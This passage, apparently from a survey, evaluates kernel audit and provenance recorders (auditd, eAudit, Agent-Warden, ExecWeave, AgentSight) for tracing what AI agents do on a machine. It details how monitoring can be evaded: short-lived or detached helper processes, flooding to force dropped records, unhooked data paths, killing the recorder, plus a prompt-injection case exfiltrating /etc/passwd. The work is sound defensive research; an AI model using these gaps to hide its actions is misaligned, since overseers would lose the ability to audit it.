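A larger buffer helps with short bursts, but only a faster reader or fewer records can prevent loss under a sustained load. Sekar and colleagues found that enlarging the ring buffer reduced losses in short tests but not in longer ones.

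An attacker can create the load on purpose. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) describes a test in which a script generated large numbers of system calls for 30 seconds at controlled rates. It reports that Sysdig, a widely used tracer, dropped more than 98% of the events on machines with 32 cores. A coding agent could cause a smaller version of this by accident, for example by searching a large directory tree with several processes at once.

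### Queue limits and failure settings in Linux's audit system

Linux's audit system holds records in a kernel queue until a program called auditd collects them. Grubb's manual page *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* gives a default limit of 64 records and warns that bursts can exceed it. If auditd stalled while 10,000 records arrived each second, a 64-record queue would fill in 6.4 milliseconds.

The kernel can then make the program that caused the record wait while auditd catches up. The default maximum in Arch Linux's *AUDIT_SET_BACKLOG_WAIT_TIME(3)* works out at 60 seconds. If there is still no room, the kernel consults a failure flag, which an administrator sets in advance:

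| Flag | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Continues without a warning |
| 1 (default) | Prints a warning and continues |
| 2 | Panics, which stops the machine |

The flag also applies when the kernel runs out of memory, exceeds a set number of messages per second or fails to send a record to auditd. But Grubb (2013) explained in *What constitutes -f failure?* that the flag covers only kernel errors. Separate settings decide what auditd does about its own errors, such as a full disk, so flag 2 alone doesn't guarantee that the machine stops whenever the log has a gap.

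Stopping the machine doesn't recover the missing record either. Records still in the queue are in memory, which a restart normally clears, so the stored log may lack the events just before the panic.

### Dropping, delaying and refusing

A system can drop records to let programs run at full speed, which leaves gaps, or it can protect the record by delaying programs. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, auditd lost no records, but a simulated mail server took about eight times as long and a shell script about five times as long.

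The software that stabilises a small drone can't wait for the audit system, because it repeats its control task hundreds of times per second. *Ellipsis* (2022) reports that, in a test with this software, Linux's audit system lost records at every tested rate above 100 repetitions per second, even with room for 50,000 records in the queue. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* reports that the audit system dropped nearly everything once the script that generated system calls reached 1% of its top speed. The waiting time could explain much of the difference between these results and the tests in which auditd lost nothing, so an investigator needs to know that setting as well as which recorder was used.

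A monitor can also refuse an operation that it cannot record, as LPM does, but it has to decide before any data moves. eAudit records a read when the call ends, which is too late to refuse the read. Its probes attach to tracepoints, where they can observe a call but not block it. Probes at the LSM hooks can block operations, but some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, don't enable those probes by default.

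Delaying or refusing operations is better for an investigator than dropping records, because the log can still support a claim that something never happened. But both let an attacker slow down or halt the machine by flooding the monitor. If the operator chooses to drop records instead, the log cannot support such a claim for the period of the flood.

### Losses in existing recorders

To measure loss, Sekar and colleagues used postmark, which simulates a mail server, and shbm, a script that repeatedly starts a small program, because they could count both programs' system calls in advance. At full speed, CamFlow lost about 66% of the counted postmark events, and ProvBPF, the container recorder described in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, lost about 98%.

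They then added pauses to the programs. CamFlow lost fewer records as the programs slowed down, but it stopped losing them only when shbm ran at about one-eighth of normal speed and postmark at about one-sixteenth. Until losses stopped, CamFlow's reader used all the processor time it could get. This supports the view that the heavy losses Houssel and colleagues later found in CamFlow came largely from a slow reader, not from filtering or merging.

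Sysdig needed the programs to run about three times slower. In further tests on a 12-core machine, it mostly kept up with a kernel compilation, which makes few system calls for the work it does, but lost over 95% of events in the worst case. On postmark, Sysdig lost about 60% of events, while two other eBPF tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost about 90%.

### How eAudit keeps up

eAudit's records average 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for auditd. It stores the type of call in one byte, uses fewer bytes for small numbers, and leaves out most of each timestamp, writing the full time only when the omitted part changes.

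Batching saves even more. On the 12-core machine, adding a message to the ring buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the reader about 2.9. Doing both for every call would cost 3.7 microseconds. With 100 records in a batch and one wake-up for every eight batches, the cost per call is

0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds.

Without the message caches, eAudit lost up to 60% of records. It lost none with batches of 18 or more, so the default batch size of 100 leaves a margin. Sekar and colleagues tested seven workloads on up to 12 cores: postmark, shbm, a web server, a kernel compilation, a file search, the archiving of a large directory, and a program that only read and wrote. The last made about 17 million calls per second, and eAudit recorded them all.

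On postmark and shbm, eAudit used 4 to 5% as much processor time as the programs themselves. Across all seven workloads, programs took about 18% longer to finish. Excluding the three workloads designed to make calls as fast as possible, the slowdown was 5.8%.

Houssel and colleagues confirmed the main result in 2026. eAudit lost no records in their network, file and process tests, while CamFlow, ProvBPF and two other recorders that build graphs lost 90 to 100% in most of them. The comparison somewhat favours eAudit, because it writes a plain stream of events and leaves the graph to be built later. But that order seems right for an investigation after the fact, because the graph isn't needed during recording and events can be lost if the buffer fills.

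eAudit's zero loss applies only to the system calls it monitors. The published list of 80 calls doesn't include sendfile, shared-memory attachment, message queues or io_uring. If the script used sendfile to copy payroll.txt to a network connection, eAudit would record that the script opened the file and made the connection, but not the copy. eAudit also reads file names at the system-call boundary, where another thread can change them. CamFlow covers more kinds of flow but loses more records under load, so neither log alone could show that something never happened on a busy machine.

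### How long a record stays exposed

If an attacker gains root access and stops the program that reads the kernel's buffers, the records still in them may be lost. In single-core tests, Sekar and colleagues found between 355 and 940 eAudit records waiting at a given moment, compared with up to 702,277 for Sysdig. They estimated that eAudit would need at least a millisecond to clear its waiting records. eAudit sends records of especially important system calls, such as those that start a program or change user, without waiting for a full batch.

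eAudit was supposed to empty each message cache within 16 milliseconds, but *Sealing the Window*, a later paper by Mishra and Sekar of the same group, measured the delay directly and reports a median of about 75 milliseconds under heavy load and 7 seconds on an idle machine, with a few cases near 100 seconds. A core checked its cache only when a program on that core made a system call, so records stayed in the cache while the core was idle.

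These delays are long enough for an attacker to gain root access and kill the recorder. Mishra and Sekar timed published attacks that did this, and the fastest took 8 milliseconds. eAudit's records were most exposed when the machine was close to idle, as a machine running a coding agent may be while the agent waits for a model's reply.

A change to eAudit makes busy cores and a background program also empty the caches of idle cores. With this change and the log sent to a protected server, the median delay fell to under 1 millisecond under heavy load and 3.6 milliseconds when the system was idle. Average overhead rose from 8.4% to 9.5%. The change is now part of eAudit, but a network outage can still leave records waiting on the machine for much longer.

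### Records that survive without their context

A log can keep every event and still not identify the processes and files involved. In *Minding the Gap* (2026), Kimm, Mishra and Sekar tested eAudit on about 52,000 system calls on a machine where many programs were already running. eAudit could not identify 75 of 190 processes or 91 of 2,561 files and other objects. Many of these processes had started before eAudit did. A read call gives only a descriptor number, so the log has no name for a file that was already open when eAudit started.

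eAudit also put 1,560 events in the wrong order, because the clocks on different cores don't agree exactly. A new process could appear to act before its parent had created it.

The extension, Improv, looks up missing details in the running kernel and numbers all events from one shared counter. It repaired every case in this test. In three larger tests, it raised the recorder's average processor use from 3.1% to 5.5% of the monitored program's. But Improv has to find an object before the object disappears, and in a file-search test five short-lived objects remained unidentified.

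*TAPAS* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an attack detector that reads existing audit logs, deliberately removes detail after capture. It keeps the graph of processes but replaces each process's files and network connections with a list of numbers summarising its behaviour. This cuts storage by a factor of up to 1,806. The summary may be enough to flag a suspicious process, but an investigator would need the original log to find out whether the process read payroll.txt.

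### Sequence numbers and loss counters

Numbering records lets a reader detect a loss, provided the kernel assigns the numbers before the records enter a buffer. If the log contains records 41, 42 and 45, two are missing. If eLog assigned the numbers on arrival instead, the same three records would be 41, 42 and 43, and the reader could not detect the loss from the numbers.

The gap doesn't show which processes or files the missing records concerned. To be safe, an investigator has to assume that any process running at the time could have read payroll.txt. Losses at the end of a log are harder to detect, because no number follows them.

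Linux's audit system counts the records it has lost, but the total doesn't show when it lost them. An administrator or an agent with root access can also reset the counter to zero with an option described in *auditctl(8)*. Copying the counter to another machine every minute would show the minute in which each loss occurred and make a reset easier to notice.

Neither method detects an event that the monitor never captured. If a program moves data through a call with no hook or probe, the kernel assigns the event no sequence number and does not count it as lost. An unbroken sequence therefore shows only that the captured records survived.

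### Why a signature cannot reveal an unwritten event

A hash chain links each record to the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the links that follow. Mishra and Sekar instead give each record a message authentication code, a short value computed from the record and a secret key. Every record has its own key, which the kernel erases after use. An attacker who later gains root access can change an earlier record but can't compute the matching code.

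Because eBPF programs can't call ordinary cryptographic libraries, the probe uses simple arithmetic. It treats the record as 64-bit blocks m₀ to mᵣ, and splits the key into two halves, K′ and K″:

code = (m₀ + m₁K′ + … + mᵣK′ʳ mod p) ⊕ K″

Here p is prime and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. For a random key, the probability that two different records give the same code is at most about r/2⁶⁴.

Signing protects only records that exist. If the monitor never records the script reading payroll.txt, there is nothing to sign, and every other record still passes the check. Similarly, if the kernel drops records before a program builds a hash chain, the chain still passes its check without them.

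If a record is lost after the kernel signs it, whether later records still pass verification depends on how the system chooses keys. The earlier systems KennyLoggings and Quicklog2 move to the next key after each record, so one missing record makes all later ones fail. Mishra and Sekar choose the key by sequence number, so record 45 still passes when 43 and 44 are missing.

The reader still can't tell whether an overloaded machine dropped records 43 and 44 or an attacker deleted them. An attacker could overload the machine to make a deletion look like an ordinary loss. Mishra and Sekar let administrators decide whether to treat every gap as a sign of attack.

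Detecting a deletion also doesn't recover the deleted records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, which builds on eAudit's design and signs records with about 6% overhead, compared with 15% for Mishra and Sekar's full system. But Mishra and Sekar say that Nitro leaves records exposed about a thousand times longer. An attacker who didn't mind leaving signs of tampering could use that time to delete the records of the break-in, and the investigator would learn that records were missing but not how the attacker got in.

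## Agent-Warden: kernel provenance with a stated scope

Agent-Warden, an eBPF recorder from September 2026, has a narrower aim than the whole-system monitors. It marks an AI agent's processes and follows the marker through other processes and regular files. Its developers list some of the data flows it leaves out.

### What an application trace leaves out

Developers often monitor agents with tools such as Langfuse, which collects a trace of model calls and tool calls. The trace contains events only from components that someone has instrumented by adding code to report them. If the agent runs a script, the trace may show the tool call that started it but not the files the script opens or the programs it starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of monitoring.

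*Agent-Warden* describes two ways for a compromised agent to exploit the gap. The agent could run a temporary script that finishes within milliseconds, before a monitor in the application checks for it. It could also start a detached helper through an intermediate process that exits immediately, so the application can no longer trace the helper back to the agent.

An ordinary file can break the trace too. Langfuse can follow a task across several programs if each one passes a trace identifier to the next, but a file doesn't carry that identifier. If the script writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later, nothing in the trace connects the script to that program.

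AgentSight observes kernel events and the agent's traffic with its model. But its filter passes on only events from the agent and its descendant processes, so it would miss the unrelated program's read.

### Four rules for passing on a marker

Agent-Warden gives each process and regular file a marker that is either on or off. The marker starts on for the agent processes that an administrator chooses to monitor, and spreads by four rules:

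- **Process creation:** a new process inherits its parent's marker, and keeps it when it runs a different program.
- **Process to file:** when a marked process writes to a regular file, the file becomes marked.
- **File to process:** when an unmarked process reads data from a marked file, the process becomes marked.
- **Exit:** when a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

The developers tested the rules on a task in which an agent's script writes a file and an unrelated monitoring script later triggers a read of the file.

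| Event | Rule | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts agent_task.sh | Process creation | agent_task.sh |
| agent_task.sh writes intermediate_config.tmp | Process to file | The file |
| agent_task.sh starts mv | Process creation | mv |
| mv renames the file to target_cpuinfo | None | Nothing; the file keeps its marker |
| file_monitor.sh, which is unrelated, starts cat | Process creation | Nothing; neither process has a marker |
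| cat reads target_cpuinfo | File to process | cat |
| cat exits | Exit | file_monitor.sh |

The file keeps its marker after being renamed because Agent-Warden attaches the marker to the inode, not the name. Agent-Warden also marks anything that file_monitor.sh writes after cat exits.

The exit rule always assumes that a child process passed something to its parent. This is useful because programs often return their results through a pipe, which Agent-Warden doesn't record. But the rule can spread the marker far beyond the agent. Suppose systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux machines, started file_monitor.sh. When file_monitor.sh exits, systemd becomes marked. It stays marked because no rule removes a marker from a running process, so every service it starts afterwards inherits the marker.

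Linux can cause the same problem by giving an orphaned process a new parent. *Agent-Warden* acknowledges that the exit rule may then mark systemd instead of the process that started the child.

### What the Boolean model defines

The developers also express the rules in Boolean algebra, where every value is 0 or 1. The vector τ has an entry for each process and file, which is 1 if that item is marked. Each event that can pass on a marker has a matrix C with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. After the event,

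τ(t + 1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, and ∨ applies OR to each pair of entries. Because C has only one 1, the equation means that the destination is marked if it was already marked or if the source is.

The next table applies the equation to four items from the test, in the order agent_task.sh, target_cpuinfo, cat and file_monitor.sh. In the last column, the monitor misses the write.

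| Event | τ if the monitor observes every event | τ if it misses the write |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| agent_task.sh writes the file | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat reads the file | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat exits | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

Both columns follow the equation correctly. The model defines how markers move once the monitor has observed an event, but *Agent-Warden* doesn't prove that every flow produces an event. It also has no equivalent of the proof by Georget and colleagues that their algorithm misses no flow in their model.

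The model also treats each event as happening at a single instant and in a definite order, whereas in Rfblare's model every flow has a beginning and an end.

### Recording on success

Agent-Warden updates a marker only after an operation succeeds. Its probes run when a kernel function returns, and they can be return probes or newer fexit programs. An fexit program receives the function's arguments and return value, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_TRACING*. Agent-Warden can therefore check that a read or write transferred at least one byte.

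LPM, by contrast, records an operation after the kernel has authorised it but before it happens. Each choice causes different errors:

| Situation | Recording on authorisation | Recording on success |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel permits an operation, which then fails | The record may show a flow that never happened | The record shows no flow |
| The monitor can't create an entry | It can refuse the operation, as LPM does | The data has already moved |
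| A read and a write overlap | The monitor may process the read too early | The monitor may process the write too late |

The pipe attack on KBlare exploited a hook that ran too early. Agent-Warden's probes could fail by running too late. Suppose agent_task.sh is writing a large file. The kernel copies the first part, and cat reads that part and finishes before the write returns. Agent-Warden processes the read while the file is still unmarked, so cat stays unmarked even though it has the agent's text. The file is marked a moment later, but no rule marks cat retroactively. The published test wouldn't reveal this error, because its script finishes writing and renames the file before cat reads it.

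Return probes can also miss calls. Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu explain in *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)* that the kernel gives each return probe a fixed number of slots, one for each call it can follow at once. If every slot is in use, the probe skips the next call and adds one to a counter. An investigator who relies on a recorder with return probes would need that counter to know whether the recorder had missed any reads or writes. The limit matters less if the function returns quickly, but a function that also handles pipes could have many calls waiting for data, each holding a slot.

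### saBPF and the guarantees of the LSM hooks

saBPF (2021) is an earlier eBPF design that records at authorisation. It lets an administrator attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks for one container, an isolated group of processes. ProvBPF, the recorder that later lost most events in tests by Sekar and colleagues, runs on it.

*Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, which introduced saBPF, makes a much broader claim than Agent-Warden's developers do. It says that saBPF guarantees a faithful and complete record of what a container does, without the races and missing entries of earlier audit tools. The paper bases this guarantee on the LSM hooks. It cites the 2002 work on their placement and the static analysis by Georget and colleagues, which it describes as verifying that at least one hook can observe each information flow in the kernel. This description overstates the result, because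 Georget and colleagues found system calls in Linux 4.3 that could move data without triggering a hook. saBPF's published changes extend eBPF but don't add the missing hooks.

saBPF's developers did check ProvBPF's output. As with CamQuery, they generated a model graph for each system call from the source code. They then ran test programs and compared the results by inspection. They also checked that ProvBPF and CamFlow produced equivalent graphs. This is good evidence that ProvBPF records ordinary calls sensibly, but an equivalent graph would share any gaps in CamFlow's.

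Attaching a program to one container also limits what the program can observe. If the agent runs inside the container and an unrelated process outside it reads a shared file, saBPF doesn't run the container's program for that read. Agent-Warden's marker can follow the file to the outside process. An administrator could get the same coverage from saBPF by attaching the program to the group that contains every process on the machine.

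saBPF needed a modified kernel, but Fomichev (2022) later added a similar way to attach LSM programs to one group of processes in Linux itself. Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) gives both access control and auditing as uses for eBPF programs at these hooks. Such a program can also block an operation by returning an error, as eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* explains. In principle, a monitor could use this to follow LPM's rule and refuse any operation for which it had no room to write an entry.

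Agent-Warden leaves blocking to future work. Its return-side probes make the recorder easier to install on distributions that don't enable eBPF programs at the LSM hooks, but they also mean that the argument from hook placement doesn't support Agent-Warden's coverage. Someone would have to show separately that every successful read and write of a regular file passes through one of the probed functions.

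### Which flows are in scope

*Agent-Warden* describes its goal as "scope-bounded capture" of process and regular-file events. The table shows how it treats each kind of flow.

| Kind of flow | Status | What the paper states |
|---|---|---|
| Regular files | Covered | Agent-Warden records successful reads, writes and renames |
| Mapped files | Excluded | The limitations say that mapped input and output is invisible |
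| Shared memory | Excluded | Support is future work |
| Pipes | Excluded | Support is future work |
| Sockets | Excluded | Support for local sockets and network connections is future work |
| Asynchronous I/O | io_uring excluded; other interfaces not stated | The limitations mention only io_uring |

The paper doesn't list pipes, sockets and shared memory among its limitations, so readers have to infer that they are excluded from its focus on regular files and its plans for future work. It also doesn't list the kernel functions it probes, so it is unclear whether a call such as sendfile, which copies a file's contents inside the kernel, counts as a read.

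The exclusions matter most when data leaves the agent's family of processes. If a helper that the agent started sends text through a socket to a database server that was already running, the server stays unmarked, and so does any file where it stores the text. An unrecorded pipe between two such helpers only removes an edge from the graph, because both helpers are already marked.

Limiting the record to regular files avoids one source of false links. In an attack dataset, Kimm and colleagues found about four billion possible paths that ran through terminal devices and /dev/null, which discards whatever a program writes to it. Most of these devices can't carry data from one program to another, but a recorder that treats them as ordinary files will link almost all the programs that use them.

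Agent-Warden's rules follow information outward from the agent, so no marker changes when the agent reads an unmarked file such as payroll.txt. The paper lists file reads among the events Agent-Warden observes, but says only that Agent-Warden sends an edge to the graph for each "relevant" event. It doesn't specify whether reading an unmarked file is relevant. An investigator would have to settle this before using the record to claim that the agent never read payroll.txt.

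### Gaps within regular files

Even regular files can lose their markers. Warden-Local, one of Agent-Warden's two versions, stores a file's marker with the kernel's in-memory inode. The marker is lost if the machine restarts or if the kernel discards the inode because memory is short. The file remains on disk, but a program that later reads it would not become marked. The developers suggest saving markers in the file system, which would take more time and storage.

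The other version, Warden-Hash, keeps process markers in a table indexed by process ID so that it can run on older kernels. Linux reuses these IDs, so the monitor has to remove each entry when its process ends. Otherwise, a later, unrelated process could inherit the marker. saBPF's developers had abandoned such tables for similar reasons and attached the data to kernel objects instead.

The rules also don't cover an unrelated process that runs a program the agent has written. For example, if a coding agent compiles a program and a scheduled job later runs it, the job could stay unmarked while running the agent's code. Linux loads the program by mapping its file into memory, and no rule passes the marker from the program file to the process. Agent-Warden's rule for running a program only links the process before the program is loaded to the process after. A shell script is less of a problem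 because its interpreter normally reads it like any other file.

Finally, the marker doesn't cover actions taken before monitoring began. If the agent had already started a helper or written a file, that helper or file stays unmarked unless a later event passes a marker to it.

### Overhead on two machines

The developers measured Agent-Warden on a desktop-class x86 machine and a smaller ARM machine. The workload started programs and read, wrote, and renamed files, repeating this cycle 1,000 times. The table gives the mean increase and standard deviation over 90 rounds.

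| Machine | Version | Running time | System processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | Warden-Hash | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 0.6% ± 3.1 |
| x86 | Warden-Local | 1.1% ± 1.4 | 2.5% ± 3.3 |
| ARM | Both | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.7% ± 0.8 |

On the ARM machine, the workload took 8.30 seconds without monitoring, so a 3.5% increase is about 0.29 seconds, or 0.29 milliseconds per cycle. On the x86 machine, it took 1.57 seconds, and normal variation between rounds was larger than the average increase. Warden-Local was no faster on either machine, although the developers had expected it to avoid some of the work of searching a shared table.

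These figures are lower than ProvBPF's overhead of 5% for a kernel compilation and 16% for a simulated mail server, but the workloads differ and ProvBPF records more kinds of flow. The Agent-Warden paper also doesn't report how many edges the ring buffer lost, so the figures don't show whether the graph stays complete under load. Lost edges do limited damage because the kernel updates the markers without waiting for the program that builds the graph. If the buffer loses the edge from agent_task.sh to the file, the kernel still marks cat when it reads the file. An investigator would find a gap in the path but could still tell that cat was connected to the agent.

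### Why one reconstructed chain is not enough

The developers ran the file test 30 times with each version on each machine, 120 runs in total, and inspected every graph by hand. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain each time. The Langfuse trace of the same task didn't connect the agent to the later reader. In one workload, an independent process tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main task ended, and Agent-Warden still linked the file to the agent.

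This shows that the kernel can supply a connection that the application trace lacks, and that the result is repeatable. If the runs are independent, 120 successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that this test would fail less than about 2.5% of the time. But the calculation applies only to this sequence of operations on these machines. Running the test more times would give no information about mapped files, sockets or overlapping writes, because the test doesn't use them.

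The developers also derived the expected graph from their four rules, so the test can find places where the program doesn't follow the rules, but not flows the rules leave out. As with Hi-Fi's malware tests, measuring completeness would require an independent list, here of the ways Linux can move data into or out of a regular file, with a test for each.

Chan and colleagues came closer to this with ProvMark, which tests one system call at a time. In their default configurations, none of the three recorders they tested captured mknodat, which can create a named pipe. A longer test that did not use mknodat would have missed the gap.

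A large collection of real activity can also have hidden gaps. Kimm and colleagues examined logs that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had released for research on detecting attacks. They chose the release with the most complete provenance they had seen, but it still contained 158,850 files and 11,600 processes that they couldn't identify. More than 75% of the files had no recorded operations, and about 90% of those were pipes, which programs rarely create without using. The recorder had often given the two ends of a pipe different names, so data appeared to enter the pipe but never leave.

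## ExecWeave and PunkGo: linking machine events to an agent's actions

Agent-Warden's marker connects a process or file to an agent, but not to a particular step in the agent's work. An agent acts through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the language model never runs anything on its own. It produces a structured request, such as the name of a shell tool and a command, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The agent framework, the software that manages this exchange, usually logs the call. An investigator who finds a suspicious process in a provenance graph has to match it to an entry in that log.

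### Two complete records and no link between them

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes what one framework, OpenClaw, stores for each tool call. One entry holds the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier. Another repeats the identifier and adds the output, a timestamp and an error flag. For a shell command, OpenClaw may also store the running time and exit code. None of these fields identifies the process that ran the command.

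Like a Langfuse trace, the framework's log records the command but not what the command then does. It would miss a helper script uploading a user's SSH keys, an example from *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026). The machine's record, by contrast, has too much detail. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that infers an agent's actions from system calls, and notes that if the monitor counts every call as an action, listing a directory can produce hundreds of them.

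Suppose the framework's log and the kernel's record are both complete. The main agent has started sub-agents A and B to handle parts of its task, and both run `python check.py` at about the same time. The framework's log contains both calls. The kernel's record contains processes 501 and 502 and shows that 502 read payroll.txt, but 502 could belong to either sub-agent. With n identical calls and n processes, there are n! possible pairings, so five of each give 120. Start times help only if the processes started in the same order as the calls, which a busy machine doesn't guarantee.

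The two records also support different claims. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) point out that a logged command doesn't prove that the process ran. Conversely, a process's network connection doesn't show which agent action caused it.

### How ExecWeave links a command to a process

ExecWeave keeps four kinds of evidence apart: the framework's reports, traffic through a model gateway, reports from the software running the model, and observations of the operating system. It combines them in one graph, but each edge keeps a note of its source. An optional step then tries to link commands to processes:

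1. It reads a command from the framework's log and skips any that its parser can't handle, such as those with certain shell syntax.
2. It searches from the time of the command for up to three seconds by default. The search period ends earlier if the framework records the call's result or another command.
3. It collects the observed processes whose program name or arguments match.
4. If exactly one process matches, it adds a link. Otherwise it adds none.

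If K(s) is the set of matching processes for command s, the rule is:

link(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise.

ExecWeave labels the link as inferred and non-causal. It gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 that reflects the type of match. The score isn't a probability and is never used to break a tie. Wong and Chen would rather leave a command unlinked than attribute it to the wrong agent.

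ExecWeave also grades the evidence behind each finding. The grades run from A, for a recognised system call with an explicit causal label, down to D for an inference and U for unclassified evidence. A finding takes the weakest grade among its supporting edges. For example, if a file access is well documented but its link to a sub-agent is inferred, the finding that the sub-agent accessed the file gets a D at best.

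### When the only candidate is the wrong one

The rule counts only the processes that ExecWeave observed, and ExecWeave takes a snapshot of the running processes every 500 milliseconds. Suppose a helper that the agent started earlier also runs `python check.py` occasionally, and the framework hasn't yet recorded a result for sub-agent A's call.

| Time | What happens | What ExecWeave records |
|---|---|---|
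| 0 ms | Sub-agent A calls the shell tool with `python check.py` | The command |
| 20 ms | Process 501 starts for this call | Nothing |
| 40 ms | Process 501 exits | Nothing |
| 300 ms | The helper starts process 502 with the same command | Nothing |
| 500 ms | Process 502 is still running and has a connection to an outside server | Process 502 and its connection |

K(s) contains only 502, so ExecWeave links A's command to 502. The graph then has a path from A to the outside server, although A's process never contacted that server. ExecWeave would have added no link if it had observed both processes or neither.

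The chance of this error depends on how often ExecWeave misses the true process. Let p be the probability that it observes the true process and q the probability that it observes the other one. If these are independent, then:

- a correct link has probability p(1 − q)
- a wrong link has probability (1 − p)q
- no link has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the other process runs long enough to appear in every snapshot, q is 1 and ExecWeave adds either the wrong link or none. Readers can see from the label "inferred" that a link may be wrong, but they can't use it to find the wrong links because the correct ones have the same label.

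Wong and Chen tested both situations with artificial event streams. When several matching processes were present, ExecWeave added no link, whereas a version that had to choose the nearest process made false links. When they removed the true process and left one impostor, ExecWeave could link the command to the impostor. A simpler rule that used only the program's path matched ExecWeave's results in every test. The tests therefore confirm that ExecWeave's rule works as written, but provide no evidence that its more elaborate matching is more accurate. They also don't show how often wrong links occur in real use.

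### What a sampling collector misses

ExecWeave's standard collector takes periodic snapshots, so it can run on Windows, macOS and Linux without a kernel component, but it misses short-lived processes. If a process lives for time L and the snapshots are a longer time T apart, the chance of catching it should be about L/T.

Wong and Chen measured this on Linux by starting short-lived processes at random points between snapshots, 30 times for each setting. The last column shows L/T, calculated from the lifetimes they measured.

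| Median lifetime | Time between snapshots | Caught, out of 30 | Expected from L/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 | 25 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 | 22 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 | 18 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 | 16 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 | 1 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 30 |

The simple formula fits most rows within the margin of error. The collector did worse than the formula predicts with the fastest snapshots, probably because scheduling and startup delays matter more at that scale. In the second row, it missed the process in 13 of 30 runs. If a long-running impostor had been present each time, the matching rule would have produced a wrong link in those 13 runs, or about 43% of the total.

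The collector also slowed programs considerably. Wong and Chen ran the same file-handling and process-starting work with and without it. The increase in the table is the median over pairs of runs, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the two times.

| File operations | Without the collector | With the collector | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| 4,000 | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
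| 20,000 | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

Startup accounts for only part of the overhead. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 operations added 2.84 seconds without the collector and 4.30 seconds with it, about 50% more.

These losses and overheads come from a portable sampling collector, not a kernel provenance monitor. A monitor at the LSM hooks runs whenever a process starts, even if the process exits right away. eAudit, which uses kernel probes instead of snapshots, also slowed programs much less in its own tests. ExecWeave's matching rule could use a kernel monitor's record, which would make false links less common. But two sub-agents running the same command would still produce two candidates, and ExecWeave would add no link.

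The portable collector also can't identify which process changed a file. On Linux, ExecWeave can use strace, which follows a program's system calls and can attribute a file access to a process. But this mode records only that a process opened the file, not what it read or wrote. ExecWeave's installation page warns that a run can succeed even when its evidence is incomplete.

### AgentSight and the model's own messages

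AgentSight uses the messages between the agent and its model instead of the framework's log. Its probes attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, so it can read the model's replies in plain text. Zheng and colleagues then match these replies to kernel events using three signals:

- **Process lineage:** the event comes from the agent or one of its descendants.
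- **Time:** the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

An agent can't hide a request from AgentSight by leaving it out of the framework's log. But Zheng and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the signals "definitively establish causal relationships". If A and B share a process and both ask for `python check.py` within the same window, each request matches both resulting processes on all three signals. Zheng and colleagues don't describe a rule for ties. The time signal also fails when a command waits several seconds for the user's approval, and a file name that a script computes while running may never appear in a reply.

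In one test, a software project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt to send the system's account file, /etc/passwd, to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the page request to the upload and merged 521 events into 37. A separate language model then read the result and identified the attack. In three ordinary development tasks, AgentSight increased running time by 2.9% on average.

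The test shows that the combined record can reveal an attack, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often the links were wrong or missing. The second model's opinion is also weaker evidence than the trace. Bühler and colleagues warn that models used as judges may miss details, and that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead them.

### Passing an identifier to the process

Matching becomes unnecessary if the framework gives each command an identifier that the kernel can record. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes such an identifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When tracing is on, Claude Code puts the identifier of the current tool execution in the environment variable TRACEPARENT, which every shell command inherits. The trace entry for the tool call also contains the ID of the sub-agent that made it. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a related mechanism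 for connecting an application's trace to its agent's tool calls.

Claude Code passes the identifier on so that other programs can add their own entries to the trace, but a provenance monitor could use it too. Hi-Fi already logs each program's environment variables at startup, so its entry for the shell would contain the identifier. The monitor could then follow the shell's descendants through the provenance graph, even if one of them deleted the variable. In the earlier example, processes 501 and 502 would have different identifiers, so the investigator could tell which sub-agent had started each.

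This depends on the framework setting the variable correctly, and Claude Code's tracing is off by default. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* also warns that trace entries can be lost before they leave the machine. Claude Code sends them every five seconds by default, and any still waiting are lost if the process is killed. The kernel's record would then contain an identifier with no matching trace entry, which would at least reveal the loss.

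### PunkGo and the actions an agent declares

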